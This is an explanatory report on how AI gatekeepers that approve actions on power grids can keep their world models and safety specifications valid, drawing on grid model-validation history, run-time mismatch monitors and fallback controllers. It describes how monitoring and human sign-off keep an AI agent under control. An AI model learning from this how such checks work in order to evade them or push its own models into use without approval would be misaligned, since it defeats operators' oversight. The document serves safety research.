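# Keeping the world models and safety specifications of AI gatekeepers valid as infrastructure changes

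## What an AI gatekeeper is checked against, and what change does to it

An AI gatekeeper is a system that sits between an AI agent and the equipment the agent controls, and lets an action through only if it can show that the action meets a written safety specification. It predicts what the action will do using a mathematical model of the equipment and its surroundings. Researchers have proposed gatekeepers for electricity grids, telecommunications networks and other infrastructure where a bad command can be costly or dangerous. This infrastructure changes as utilities connect new plants, contractors update software, crews take lines out of service, and regulators rewrite the rules. A model that matched the grid in January can be wrong by June, and a gatekeeper that still uses it will approve actions based on outdated facts.

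Grid engineers, railway signallers and the operators of large computer networks have long dealt with the same problem, mostly without AI. Their practice is the best evidence on whether a gatekeeper could stay valid, but it has to be adapted carefully, since a procedure that suits a yearly planning study may be too slow or too loose for a machine that approves commands every few minutes.

The term "gatekeeper" comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a British programme to build gatekeepers. The uses it lists include real-time power dispatch, which energy storage makes harder, and keeping network models up to date as households install rooftop solar panels, so the thesis already included the maintenance problem.

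### A grid with batteries

Suppose an AI dispatches the large batteries on a regional grid, telling each one every five minutes how much power to take in or give out. Whether an instruction is safe depends mainly on frequency and voltage.

Frequency is the rate at which alternating current cycles, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same across a connected grid, and it falls when customers draw more power than the plants supply. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place, and operators try to keep it within a few per cent of its nominal value. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which the *Grid Glossary*, an online reference, describes as power that does no useful work but sustains the electromagnetic fields that alternating-current equipment needs. A shortage of reactive power can lower voltage, and a surplus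 raises it.

Batteries and solar panels produce direct current, so they connect to the grid through inverters, which convert it to alternating current. Software largely determines how an inverter responds to grid disturbances, whereas physics fixes much of a heavy spinning generator's response. In an order printed in the Federal Register (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, explained that most installed inverter-based plants track grid conditions within milliseconds and react almost at once. But some lack the settings to support the grid in a disturbance, and they cut their output, pause or disconnect when voltage or frequency swings.

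ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a presentation from an association of grid specialists, distinguishes automatic controls, which act within seconds when a measurement crosses a threshold, from setpoint changes, which take minutes and often involve an operator. The battery AI works on the slower timescale. Between its instructions, the inverters follow their own programming, so any argument that an instruction is safe has to rest on assumptions about software the AI does not control.

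### Model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the design into three parts.

The world model describes how the agent's actions affect the outside world. Formally, it is a function m(s, a) that takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. In the battery example, the state includes which lines are in service, how much power customers are drawing, how full each battery is and the voltage at each substation. The model returns a set because some things can't be given a single probability. For example, nobody can say exactly how many drivers will plug in their cars at six o'clock, so the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the proof has to hold for every case in that range.

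The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. For the batteries, it might require a probability of at most one in 10,000 that any substation's voltage will leave the range of 95 to 105 per cent of nominal during the next day. Mathematically, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and a model m. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have collective deliberation, rather than the developer alone, determine the acceptable level of risk.

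The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. The authors grade verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, where a person can read and check the proof. They think strong assurance needs Level 8 or above. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. It may also produce a proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a simple program can check. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI, but the checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so an operator doesn't have to trust or understand the AI that found the proof.

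This calculation takes a policy, a model and a specification as inputs, and the proof relates only those three to each other. The only link to the real grid is a further condition in the definition, that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of assuming too much. No theorem proves that this condition holds, so Dalrymple's programme thesis calls for teams of people to audit the models, on which everything else depends.

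### How a correct proof comes to approve an unsafe action

For example, discharging a battery at the end of a long rural line raises the local voltage. In the model, the battery's inverter is set to absorb reactive power as voltage climbs, which keeps the voltage under 105 per cent even at full discharge. The verifier proves that the voltage stays under that level, and the gatekeeper lets the instruction through. Then a contractor updates the inverter's firmware, which resets the control to a mode that ignores voltage. The next full discharge takes the line to 108 per cent.

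The proof is correct, and its certificate will pass if checked again, because the checker reads the certificate and the model, and neither has changed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act on the physical world, makes the general point that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong or an action has a different effect from the one modelled.

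A better model of physics would not have prevented this. In the most ambitious case that Dalrymple and colleagues consider, a world model has a formal proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. They concede, however, that even a perfect model of physical dynamics leaves out facts about initial conditions that only observation can supply. The mode of one inverter on a rural line is such a fact.

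Critics of the approach can go further and argue that the world is too complicated to model well enough for any proof to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can account for uncertainty in the model, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which modeling at least makes explicit. The second reply is persuasive, but the first helps only with uncertainty that somebody thought to include, and the firmware reset causes damage because nobody thought to include it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

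### Four kinds of change

Changes to a grid differ in what they disturb, and so in how much work it takes to restore the guarantee.

| What changes | Battery example | World model | Safety specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | A crew switches a line out | Same model, new input | Unaffected | Holds if it covered this state; otherwise needs a new run |
| Parameter | A firmware update alters an inverter setting | New value in the same equations | Unaffected | Needs a new run, unless it allowed for a range that includes the new value |
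| Structure | A new type of plant connects | New equations and variables | May need to cover new places or quantities | Needs rebuilding wherever the new part has an influence |
| Requirement | The regulator sets a new voltage limit | Usually unaffected | Rewritten | Needs a new run if the limit is tighter |

A change of state is the mildest kind of change, provided the gatekeeper receives correct data about it. Grid models routinely allow a line to be in or out of service, and a proof can cover both cases in advance. The danger is that a faulty signal will report a line as in service when it is out, and the gatekeeper will then reason correctly from the wrong grid state.

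Parameter changes are harder to notice, because nothing visible happens when someone edits a setting, but they can still matter. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's grid reliability standards, and its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) lists plant controller settings and limiter thresholds among the values that strongly affect how a facility behaves. A cautious modeller can allow for some drift by using an interval in the proof instead of a single value. This makes the gatekeeper more restrictive, because the batteries must then stay safe under the worst setting in the interval.

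That precaution does not work for structural changes. If the model has no equations for a kind of plant, no interval around the old numbers will represent it. The specification can also become outdated. A rule that lists the substations whose voltage must stay in the band does not cover a substation built after the list was written.

When a requirement becomes looser, the old certificate remains valid. For example, a proof that voltage stays within 5 per cent of nominal also proves that it stays within 10 per cent. A tighter limit requires a new proof, and the agent may turn out not to meet it. Occasionally, a new rule also requires a change to the model. If the regulator were to limit how fast voltage may change within a second, the rule could not be expressed in a model with five-minute time steps.

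### What model error does to a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a deliberately simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, it will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)^n

At one instruction every five minutes, n = 1,000 covers about three and a half days. Over that period, the formula gives about 0.90 for e = 0.0001 and about 0.37 for e = 0.001. For a guarantee of 0.99 over a full year of five-minute steps, e would have to be about one in ten million. These guarantees are lower bounds, because the formula counts every model error as a violation and many errors would do no harm. Even so, a lower bound of 0.37 is far below what anyone would accept for a power grid.

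The formula holds only if e caps the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If e caps only the overall chance of error at each step, and how errors cluster or spread out is unknown, the safe course is to add the chances up, which gives a lower bound of 1 − ne on the chance of no errors. That bound is still 0.90 in the first case but zero in the second, where it guarantees nothing.

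Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a rigorous version for Markov chains, models in which the next state depends only on the present one. They pair states of the two systems, here the model and the real grid. Two states can be paired if they look the same to an observer and if, for any set of states, the probability that one moves into it is at most e higher than the probability that the other moves into the matching set. The probability of any observable course of events over k steps then differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − e)^k, which is at most k times e. No tighter bound than 1 − (1 − e)^k is possible without further assumptions. The result also covers proofs that allow some risk. For example, if the chance of safe operation over 1,000 steps is 0.999 in the model and e = 0.0001, the real chance is at least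 0.999 − 0.095, or about 0.90.

Every pair of states the systems can reach has to satisfy the condition, so a small average error is not enough. A grid model might predict ordinary afternoons almost perfectly but go wrong whenever lightning strikes a line, and e would have to be large enough to cover the error during the strike. Bian and Abate also show that under a more obvious way of comparing one-step probabilities, the error can reach 1 within two steps, however small e is.

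The formula also takes e as fixed, and changes to infrastructure do the most damage by making that assumption false. After the firmware reset, the model is wrong about the rural battery whenever the voltage is high, so the e that engineers estimated from last year's data no longer applies to the current grid.

### Noticing a mismatch during operation

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system as it runs and disabling the AI when observations suggest that the model is inaccurate. Since an abrupt stop can be dangerous, a simpler and more trustworthy backup has to take over. For the batteries, this might be a fixed, cautious charging schedule. They also suggest deploying the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. In the formula above, cutting the period from 1,000 steps to 100 raises the floor from 0.37 to 0.90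 when e is 0.001. But the step count restarts only if someone has checked the model in the meantime, because a second proof that relies on the same outdated model provides no further assurance.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a run-time monitor can work. It defines a real system as consistent with a model if, after every possible history, the true probabilities for the next observation lie within the range the model allows. The running example is an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells. In the model, each intended move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. An unmodelled wind to the right makes rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55, both outside the range.

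The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. In one version, it multiplies the score by 1.1 each time a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 each time one fails. If the model is correct, the score cannot grow on average, because the expected multiplier is 0.995 even at the highest success probability the model allows. Under the real wind, the expected multiplier is 1.065, so the score grows on average. The monitor raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5 per cent. Under the real wind, this would typically take somewhat under 70 moves to the right, or between five and six hours at five minutes a step.

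Across 925 test cases in 23 simulated environments, Kurečka and colleagues cut detection times and missed substantially fewer mismatches, though they still missed some. Monitoring a grid has a more basic limit, because an inverter's wrong response to a severe fault can't be observed until such a fault occurs, and by then the alarm may come too late to help.

### Model verification, model validation and who is responsible for them

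Grid engineers have long checked their models in other ways, under names that are easy to confuse. In February 2026 FERC approved official definitions, along with new standards for modelling solar, wind and battery plants. As the Federal Register sets them out, model validation means checking a simulation against measurements to see how well the model reproduces what the equipment really did. Model verification means checking the model's structure and parameter values against the documents that record how the equipment was designed and set up.

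The gatekeeper's verifier does formal verification, which proves that a design meets its specification if the model is true. Model verification and model validation instead check the model itself, the first against paperwork and the second against the behaviour of the real plant. For the rural battery, model verification would catch the firmware reset only if the contractor had recorded the new mode. Validation could catch it without any paperwork, but only with measurements from a moment when the voltage was high enough for the setting to matter. NERC warns that an inverter's response to a large disturbance cannot be confidently extrapolated from small tests, and that large disturbances seldom happen when an engineer needs one. Neither model verification nor model validation, as FERC defines them, yields the e in the formula. Close agreement between two curves tells an engineer something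 useful about the model, but doesn't provide a probability to use in a proof.

These checks also involve more than one company. WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, tells newcomers that a company that builds a generator becomes a generator owner and must deal with six other roles, which other organisations may fill. A generator operator runs the plant. Transmission owners own the lines, and transmission operators run them. Transmission planners and planning coordinators study whether the network will cope in future, and a balancing authority matches supply and demand in its area. According to FERC's order, there are 1,834 generator owners, 341 transmission owners, 208 transmission planners, 62 planning coordinators and 97 balancing authorities.

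Under NERC's standards, owners supply models of their equipment, and the transmission planner accepts or rejects them against requirements it wrote with the planning coordinator. In the battery example, the owner's contractor knows about the reset, the planner keeps the model, and a control room elsewhere depends on the result. The gatekeeper will keep approving full discharges on the rural line until the owner reports the new setting and the planner accepts a corrected model.

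## Testing grid models against recordings: the 1996 outage in the western United States

When nobody reports a changed setting, engineers can still find it by comparing the model with recordings of what the equipment did. On 10 August 1996, a disturbance on the western North American grid cut off 7.49 million customers, although the same disturbance died away in the engineers' planning model. No AI was involved, but the planning model had much the same role as a gatekeeper's world model, because operators relied on it to decide how much power the main lines could safely carry.

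### The outage

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's high-voltage grid. That Saturday was very hot, and a lot of power was flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River towards California. Dams on the lower Columbia were running few generators, partly because of programmes to restore migrating fish, so there was little reactive power to support the voltage. Two major lines were already out of service.

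At 15:42 a third line sagged close to a tree and flashed over, and the 1,300 MW it had been carrying shifted to other lines. About five minutes later a faulty relay disconnected a smaller line, and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, thirteen generators at McNary dam began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power on the lines to California started to swing back and forth about once every four seconds.

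Automatic generation control, a central system that signals selected plants to make up for lost output, then raised generation mainly on the upper Columbia. The replacement power had to cross the same weakened lines, and the swings grew. At 15:48:52 the alternating-current lines between Oregon and California disconnected, and the western grid broke into four islands.

### The same event in the planning model

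The BPA engineers simulated the same sequence of losses using the standard database of the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the predecessor of WECC. In the simulation the swings died out, the voltage held, and the frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as it had in the real outage. Engineers at Powertech Labs, who studied the event separately, put the damping in the standard model at 8.1 per cent, which makes each swing about 40 per cent smaller than the one before.

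Kosterev and colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- **The direct-current line to Los Angeles.** The database gave it two terminals and simplified controls, which held its power constant. The real line had older and newer converters at each end that reacted differently to falling voltage, and it joined in the swings.
- **Automatic generation control.** Simulations of this kind usually leave it out. The engineers added it at three dams.
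- **Governors on large steam turbines.** A governor raises a plant's output when frequency falls. The database assumed that the steam plants would respond promptly, but the way operators ran many of them meant a response could take minutes. Switching off these governors in the model brought the simulated frequency very close to the real one.
- **Voltage controls near the lower Columbia.** Two plants were operating in a mode that limited their reactive power, and an operator had intervened by hand at a third.
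- **Customers' demand.** The simulated grid was still too stable, so the engineers replaced the simple load model with one that included motors, to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

With these changes, the simulated swings grew by about 49 per cent per cycle just before the break-up, compared with 62 per cent in the recordings. Earlier in the event, the simulated and recorded swings both grew by about 18 per cent per cycle. Several of the changes were structural, adding equipment or behaviour that the model had lacked.

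The simulation matched the recordings well, but the engineers had given it the McNary trips as an input. Their studies found that the grid would have stayed stable if those generators had kept running. The corrected model therefore explains what happened after the trips, but would not have predicted that thirteen generators would disconnect. A gatekeeper with the same model would need a separate reason to consider that possibility.

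Engineers also disputed the cause. In a discussion printed with the paper, three Powertech engineers said they had reproduced the growing swings without any motor models, mainly by changing how demand responds to voltage. In their model, adjusting the stabilisers (controls that damp such swings) at just three plants in southern California would have prevented the instability. The BPA team emphasised overstressed lines and a shortage of reactive power, and found that extra capacitors could have prevented the outage. The team replied that Powertech had chosen its load model without regard to what customers were actually using, and that a model that fits one condition well may fit others badly. The objection is sound, but no one could tell from a recording of one afternoon which model would do better on another day.

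Another discussant, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, pointed out that a WSCC working group had reported nearly all of these modelling problems years earlier. The BPA team acknowledged that the council's working groups had made recommendations that were approved but never carried out.

### Lower limits, then a test of every generator

After the outage, grid operators cut the limit on the California–Oregon lines from 4,800 MW to 3,200 MW, and on the direct-current line from 3,100 MW to 2,000 MW. According to NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a successful validation study was one of the main conditions for restoring the old limits. Building a model of the grid's condition just before the event took nearly a year, and matching it to the recordings took another six months. If a gatekeeper's model failed this badly, its backup might have to run for months rather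 than hours.

The council also required owners to test every generator larger than 10 MW. Engineers who visited the plants found models that had the wrong type of voltage control or included stabilisers that were out of service. They also found badly tuned and malfunctioning equipment, which they could fix on the spot. WECC's predecessor had a working group certify each tested generator for five years, or until its equipment changed. Under a later WECC guideline, owners who modify their equipment need to retest only the parts of the model that the change could affect. They have 180 days to revalidate a model after learning that it doesn't match the plant. That may be reasonable for planning studies, but a gatekeeper that approves commands every five minutes would make more than 50,000 decisions in that time.

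A governor that works in a test may be switched off or overridden in daily operation, so testing did not solve the governor problem. Pereira, Undrill and colleagues (2003), in *A new thermal governor modeling approach in the WECC*, reported that only about 40 per cent of the simulated governor response occurred when large generators tripped. In May 2001, engineers had turned off automatic generation control across the entire western grid and dropped generation at two dams to see how the governors responded by themselves. Many thermal plants in the south did not respond, and others responded but soon returned to their scheduled output. Operators now classify their units by these differences in response, as *Using Synchrophasors for Frequency Response Analysis in the Western Interconnection* (2015) describes.

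If a model predicts that frequency will settle 0.1 Hz low after a power plant trips, but only 40 per cent of the modelled response arrives, frequency will settle about 0.25 Hz low, ignoring any fall in demand. A gatekeeper using that model could prove that an action keeps frequency within limits when the actual drop, two and a half times as large as predicted, would exceed them.

### Playing a disturbance back into a plant's model

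Conventional tests take a generator out of normal operation. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Model Validation and Calibration using Synchrophasors*, put the cost at $15,000 to $35,000 per generator. Natural disturbances offer a cheaper test if someone is recording. The usual recorder is a phasor measurement unit, which measures voltage, current and frequency many times a second and timestamps the readings so that engineers can line them up across the grid. The method, often called playback, works as follows:

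1. **Record a disturbance** where the plant connects to the grid. WECC (2020) asks for at least 20 samples a second for 30 seconds, and for an event that moves the voltage by more than 2 per cent or the frequency by more than 0.05 Hz.
2. **Set the model's starting point** to match the plant just before the event, including its output and which units were running.
3. **Feed in the recorded voltage and frequency.** The simulation forces these two quantities to follow the recording at the connection point. The rest of the grid acts on the plant through them, so engineers do not have to model it.
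4. **Compare the active and reactive power** that the model produces with the recording. WECC's guidance looks at the shape of the curves, the speed of the response, any delay or overshoot, and the initial and final values.
5. **Adjust the model** if they disagree. This can mean changing a few influential parameters within plausible ranges, or replacing part of the model's structure.
6. **Test it on a different event**, without any further adjustment.

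BPA began using this method to check models that had already passed conventional tests. *Power Plant Model Validation* (Kosterev, 2016) lists 12 conventional plants that BPA was monitoring, with 130 generators and 21,145 MW of capacity. *Power Plant Model Validation and Performance Monitoring* (Kosterev, Yang and Etingov, 2013) reports that 60 to 70 per cent of the models did not match the recordings even after baseline testing. In one case, two consultants had tested the same plant and produced different models, and the recording showed that both were wrong.

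Playback also detects equipment failures. The same BPA presentation describes a stabiliser that worked during one recorded event but had failed by the next. At another plant, the controller reported a normal state while the recordings showed an abnormal response, and an inspection found an internal fault. A gatekeeper that relied on the controller's status signal would have missed the fault, and playback would have found it only after the next sufficiently large disturbance.

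### A plant that should respond but doesn't

Droop is the percentage fall in frequency that would make a governor raise a plant's output by its full rated capacity. With 5 per cent droop on a 60 Hz grid, that takes a fall of 3 Hz. For smaller changes, the expected response is

ΔP = −P × Δf / (f₀ × R)

where P is the plant's rated capacity, Δf the change in frequency, f₀ the normal frequency and R the droop. If a 200 MW plant has 5 per cent droop and frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, its output should rise by 200 × 0.1 / (60 × 0.05), or about 6.7 MW. The formula assumes that the plant has spare capacity and no deadband, which is a range of small frequency changes that the governor ignores.

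Suppose the recording shows no rise at all. There are several possible explanations, and different data would test each one.

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The governor was off or had failed | Control logs and an inspection; recordings of other events |
| The plant was already at full output | Its maximum output that day; its response when frequency rises |
| The deadband is 0.1 Hz or wider | The controller's settings; a recording of a larger fall in frequency |
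| A second controller returned output to its scheduled value | A faster recording, which should show a brief rise |
| An operator or central control lowered output at the same time | Dispatch instructions and the plant's set-point history |
| The power measurement was frozen or faulty | A second meter; whether the signal shows its usual small fluctuations |

A modest error in the droop setting cannot explain the flat line. With 10 per cent droop the plant would still add 3.3 MW, and with 5 per cent droop and a deadband of 0.04 Hz it would add 4 MW. A meter that reads 1 per cent high would not hide the rise either. But an automatic fitting program that can change only the droop will keep raising it until the simulated response almost disappears and the curves match. If the governor was off only that afternoon, the model will be wrong the next day.

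Real plants show most of this variety. Etingov, Nassif and colleagues (2026) examined eight frequency events in one month of data from Puerto Rico in *A Practical Method to Monitor Generator Frequency Response and Screen Governor Models*. One large generator's governor was working in three of the events and apparently off in the other five. Two similar units had a droop of about 10 per cent, but the planning model used 5 per cent and so predicted about twice the response. For another pair, the simple formula gave a droop of about 20 per cent, but playback showed that the model's 5 per cent was right. A slow second controller was altering the response, so changing the model to match the formula would have made it less accurate.

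The generator whose governor works only some of the time is the hardest of these cases for a gatekeeper, because no fixed droop value describes it. The safest assumption is that the governor may be off, which means keeping more reserve elsewhere. The operator could relax that assumption while recent recordings show the governor working, but would then accept some risk that it has failed since the last event.

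### Several models can fit one recording

Now suppose the 200 MW plant adds 3.3 MW when frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. A droop of 10 per cent with no deadband fits this exactly, and so does a droop of 5 per cent with a deadband of 0.05 Hz, because the governor then responds only to the second half of the fall. If frequency falls by 0.3 Hz, the first model predicts 10 MW and the second 16.7 MW. If it falls by only 0.05 Hz, the first predicts 1.7 MW and the second predicts no response. Neither model is more cautious in every case, so a gatekeeper would have to keep both and require an action to be safe under each until a second event rules one out.

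The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated test in which engineers tuned five generator parameters against ten events. The model's power output then matched the simulated measurements better, but one parameter had moved further from its true value of 1.70, from 1.80 to 1.58. In another test, with twelve events available for training, eight corrupted parameters all returned to within about 0.1 per cent of their true values. This result is encouraging, but the model in the simulation had exactly the right structure, which can't be guaranteed for a real plant. Wang and colleagues also warn that some parameter sets that fit equally well may make the simulated system unstable under other conditions.

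*A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers* (2026) shows the same ambiguity for a large customer, using synthetic recordings from a simulated data centre that stops drawing power when the voltage stays too low for too long. Parameters fitted to one nearby fault reproduced that fault as accurately as the true parameters did, but could give the wrong timing in other disturbances. With a slower, more distant disturbance added, the method could estimate the voltage threshold at 0.690 of nominal, close to the true 0.70, and the delay at 0.064 seconds, 28 per cent longer than the true 0.05.

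More recordings help only if they cover sufficiently different disturbances. Most are of small disturbances, which seldom push a plant to its limits or trigger its protection. WECC therefore asks owners to make a reasonable effort to check protection settings and reactive power limits separately. Under the newer continental standard, NERC requires verification of protection models but not validation. This leaves a gap, because a document check can confirm a device's intended setting but not that the device will work as set. The 1996 outage began with this kind of failure, when the McNary generators tripped as their protection malfunctioned.

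A load model that fits past events well can still fail under new conditions. After a poorly damped swing in August 2000, engineers in the western United States adjusted the share of motors in their load model until it matched both that event and the 1996 outage. The model was a useful stopgap for studying swings between north and south. But when engineers used it to simulate faults near large numbers of home air conditioners, it predicted that the voltage would recover at once, when in reality the air conditioners' motors stalled and recovery took seconds. As NERC explains, engineers needed a different kind of motor model, which matching the two earlier events had not revealed.

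### Automatic and continuous validation

Recent tools make playback faster and more frequent. *Verify & Validate + Calibrate Tool (V²Cal) for Automated Model Parameters Tuning* (Etingov and Biswas, 2026) presents software that extracts events from recordings, runs the playback, ranks the parameters by influence and tunes those the user selects. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of each simulation to choose which values to try next. A related tool that screens the whole fleet is already in operational use in Puerto Rico. It works with ordinary control-room data sampled every two seconds, which is fast enough to show whether a plant sustains its response but too slow to capture most protection actions.

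*Observability and parameter estimation of a generic model* (2025) goes a step further, towards continuous updating. It uses one combined model to represent many small resources, such as rooftop solar systems. The method first determines which parameters can be estimated from the data, then estimates them with a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates as each new measurement arrives. On a test system, the estimated values reproduced the response more closely than a standard set of values from NERC, which deviated noticeably, particularly while the response was changing. But the test disturbance repeatedly pushed the system through different voltage levels. Without such a disturbance, the filter would still produce estimates, but the measurements would contain little information about how the equipment behaves in a fault.

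The measurements need checking too. Grid instruments read high voltages and currents through transformers whose accuracy drifts. *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data* (2025) estimates the resulting errors together with the electrical properties of the lines. In a trial on four connected substations of a US utility, two sets of data gave identical line estimates, and the results suggested that recalibrating every few months would be enough. Nobody knew the true values, so the trial could test only whether the estimates were consistent, and an error common to both sets could have gone unnoticed.

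Faster fitting makes it more important to separate fitting a model from deciding whether to accept it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) proposes that engineers set the acceptance criterion and freeze the model, including its firmware and protection settings, before they test it on an event they did not use for fitting. The older NERC guidance relies more on engineering judgement than on a rigid pass mark. That works when an experienced planner reads the curves, but a machine needs a definite criterion to apply. According to the 2026 paper, phasor measurements at 30 to 60 frames a second are also too slow to check timing to within a few milliseconds, so some claims need faster recorders.

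Etingov and Biswas plan to let AI agents operate their tool through plain-language instructions. An agent could usefully run playback after every disturbance and propose a corrected model within minutes. It should not be able to install that model in a gatekeeper itself, because a bad fit to one night's event could widen what the gatekeeper allows the next morning. Before the gatekeeper uses the model, the transmission planner or someone with equivalent authority would have to accept it, and the verifier would then have to rerun the affected proofs.

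## Solar plants and data centres that grid models misdescribe

Someone has to know a plant's actual settings before a transmission planner can accept a corrected model, and the owners of solar, wind and battery plants often don't know them. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About 10,000 MW of that loss came between 2020 and 2024, as more of these plants connected. NERC counts poor models and poor study practices among the causes. In several events, it found systematic errors in the models of the plants involved, including models that owners had supplied for pre-connection studies.

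Data centres have since caused similar surprises on the demand side, and the rules for modelling them are several years behind those for solar plants.

### One fault near Odessa, Texas

On 4 June 2022 a surge arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage spikes, failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit. Relays cleared the fault normally, in a small fraction of a second. The grid lost 2,555 MW, when it should have lost only the generation at the faulted plant. Solar plants with no fault of their own accounted for 1,711 MW of the loss. A similar fault in May 2021 had already cut solar output in the same area by about 1,100 MW, and some plants failed to stay connected both times.

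Investigators from NERC and its Texas regional body traced the solar losses to several protective functions inside the inverters. Some inverters tripped on a brief surge of current or voltage. Others reacted to a phase jump, a sudden shift in the timing of the alternating wave. Inverter software can misclassify that shift as a loss of connection to the grid, which is supposed to trigger a shutdown.

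The usual planning simulation, a positive-sequence model, could not have predicted many of these trips. It treats the three phases of the grid as balanced and follows only the slower changes in the size and timing of the wave. It therefore typically has no equation for a phase-jump trip, and adjusting its parameters can't add one. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model simulates the wave itself in microsecond steps and can include the inverter's fast protection, but it takes much longer to run and usually depends on code from the manufacturer.

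Odessa also exposes a weakness in a common safety specification, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single large unit. A gatekeeper could approve a battery schedule that provably satisfies this rule but leaves too little reserve for a fault that removes a dozen solar plants at once. The proof would have to account for plants failing together, so the modeller would need to know which plants have similar settings.

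### Four records of the same setting

In June 2024 NERC issued an alert about the quality of these models. Its recommendations were voluntary, but owners of inverter-based plants had to return a worksheet describing their settings. For 150 plants, NERC then compared four records of each setting:

1. the field setting, which is the value the owner reported as installed in the equipment
2. the model value that the owner typed into another part of the worksheet
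3. the model file that the owner submitted, in the format simulation software reads
4. the system-wide model that planners use for an entire interconnected grid

The table gives the share of comparisons in which two records matched. It leaves out the typed model values.

| Setting | What it controls | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and system-wide model | Field and system-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
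| Frequency response flag | Whether the plant reacts to frequency at all | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Down droop gain | How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Up droop gain | How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | How far frequency must fall before it reacts | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | How far frequency must rise before it reacts | 40% | 70% | 33% |
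| Low-voltage ride-through threshold | The voltage below which the controller enters its fault mode | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High-voltage ride-through threshold | The voltage above which it enters its fault mode | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The 87 per cent match on the on/off flag is less reassuring than it looks, because for roughly one plant in eight the system-wide model and the owner's record still differ on whether the plant responds to frequency at all. A setting with only two values will also match fairly often by chance. If both records showed the response switched on at four plants in five but were otherwise unrelated, they would still match for 68 per cent of plants.

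The droop gain is the inverse of the droop, so a droop of 5 per cent corresponds to a gain of 20. For high frequencies, the gain in the system-wide model matched the gain set in the field in only 30 per cent of comparisons. The high-frequency gain matters when a large customer disconnects and the grid suddenly has too much power.

Ride-through is a plant's ability to stay connected and keep supporting the grid while voltage or frequency is abnormal. The thresholds in the table determine when a controller changes its behaviour. If the real threshold is 80 per cent of nominal voltage but the model uses 90 per cent, the two will respond differently when a distant fault pulls the voltage down to 85 per cent. The simulated plant enters its fault mode and changes the current it injects, while the real plant does neither. An operator could then rely on voltage support that the real plant does not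 provide.

For that low-voltage threshold, the value owners typed in matched their own model file 93 per cent of the time but matched the equipment in the field only 35 per cent of the time. Owners had evidently copied accurately from one document to another, and most of the disagreement was between the documents and the equipment. Planners introduced further differences when they built the system-wide model. If the two rounds of error were unrelated, 0.38 × 0.69, or about 26 per cent, of the thresholds would be correct, close to the 27 per cent that NERC found.

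Checking a gatekeeper's model only against the owner's file would therefore reveal little about the plant. The owner's file is also not always more accurate than the system-wide model, which matched the field value of the up droop gain slightly more often.

These percentages don't show how far apart the mismatched values were. A deadband that differs by a few thousandths of a hertz may be harmless, while a gain of 0 instead of 20 removes the response. The field settings also came from the owners' worksheets, not from inspections, so some mismatches may be errors in the worksheets.

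NERC extended its first deadline from 2 September 2024 to 1 November because so few owners had responded. It had asked for information it reasonably expected owners to have at hand, but several large owners had difficulty finding even basic controller settings, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheet. If the owners with the best records were the most likely to reply, the rest of the fleet may be in worse shape than the 150 plants.

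Five manufacturers accounted for 83.1 per cent of the reported capacity. This could make the models easier to correct, because a few companies could supply most of the missing settings in a standard format. However, one faulty software update could alter many plants in the same week. A gatekeeper that treated each plant's model error as independent would badly underestimate that risk.

About two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability, so plants could disconnect during disturbances that their equipment could have survived. NERC accepts that protection needs some margin to keep people and equipment safe, but considers many of these limits artificial.

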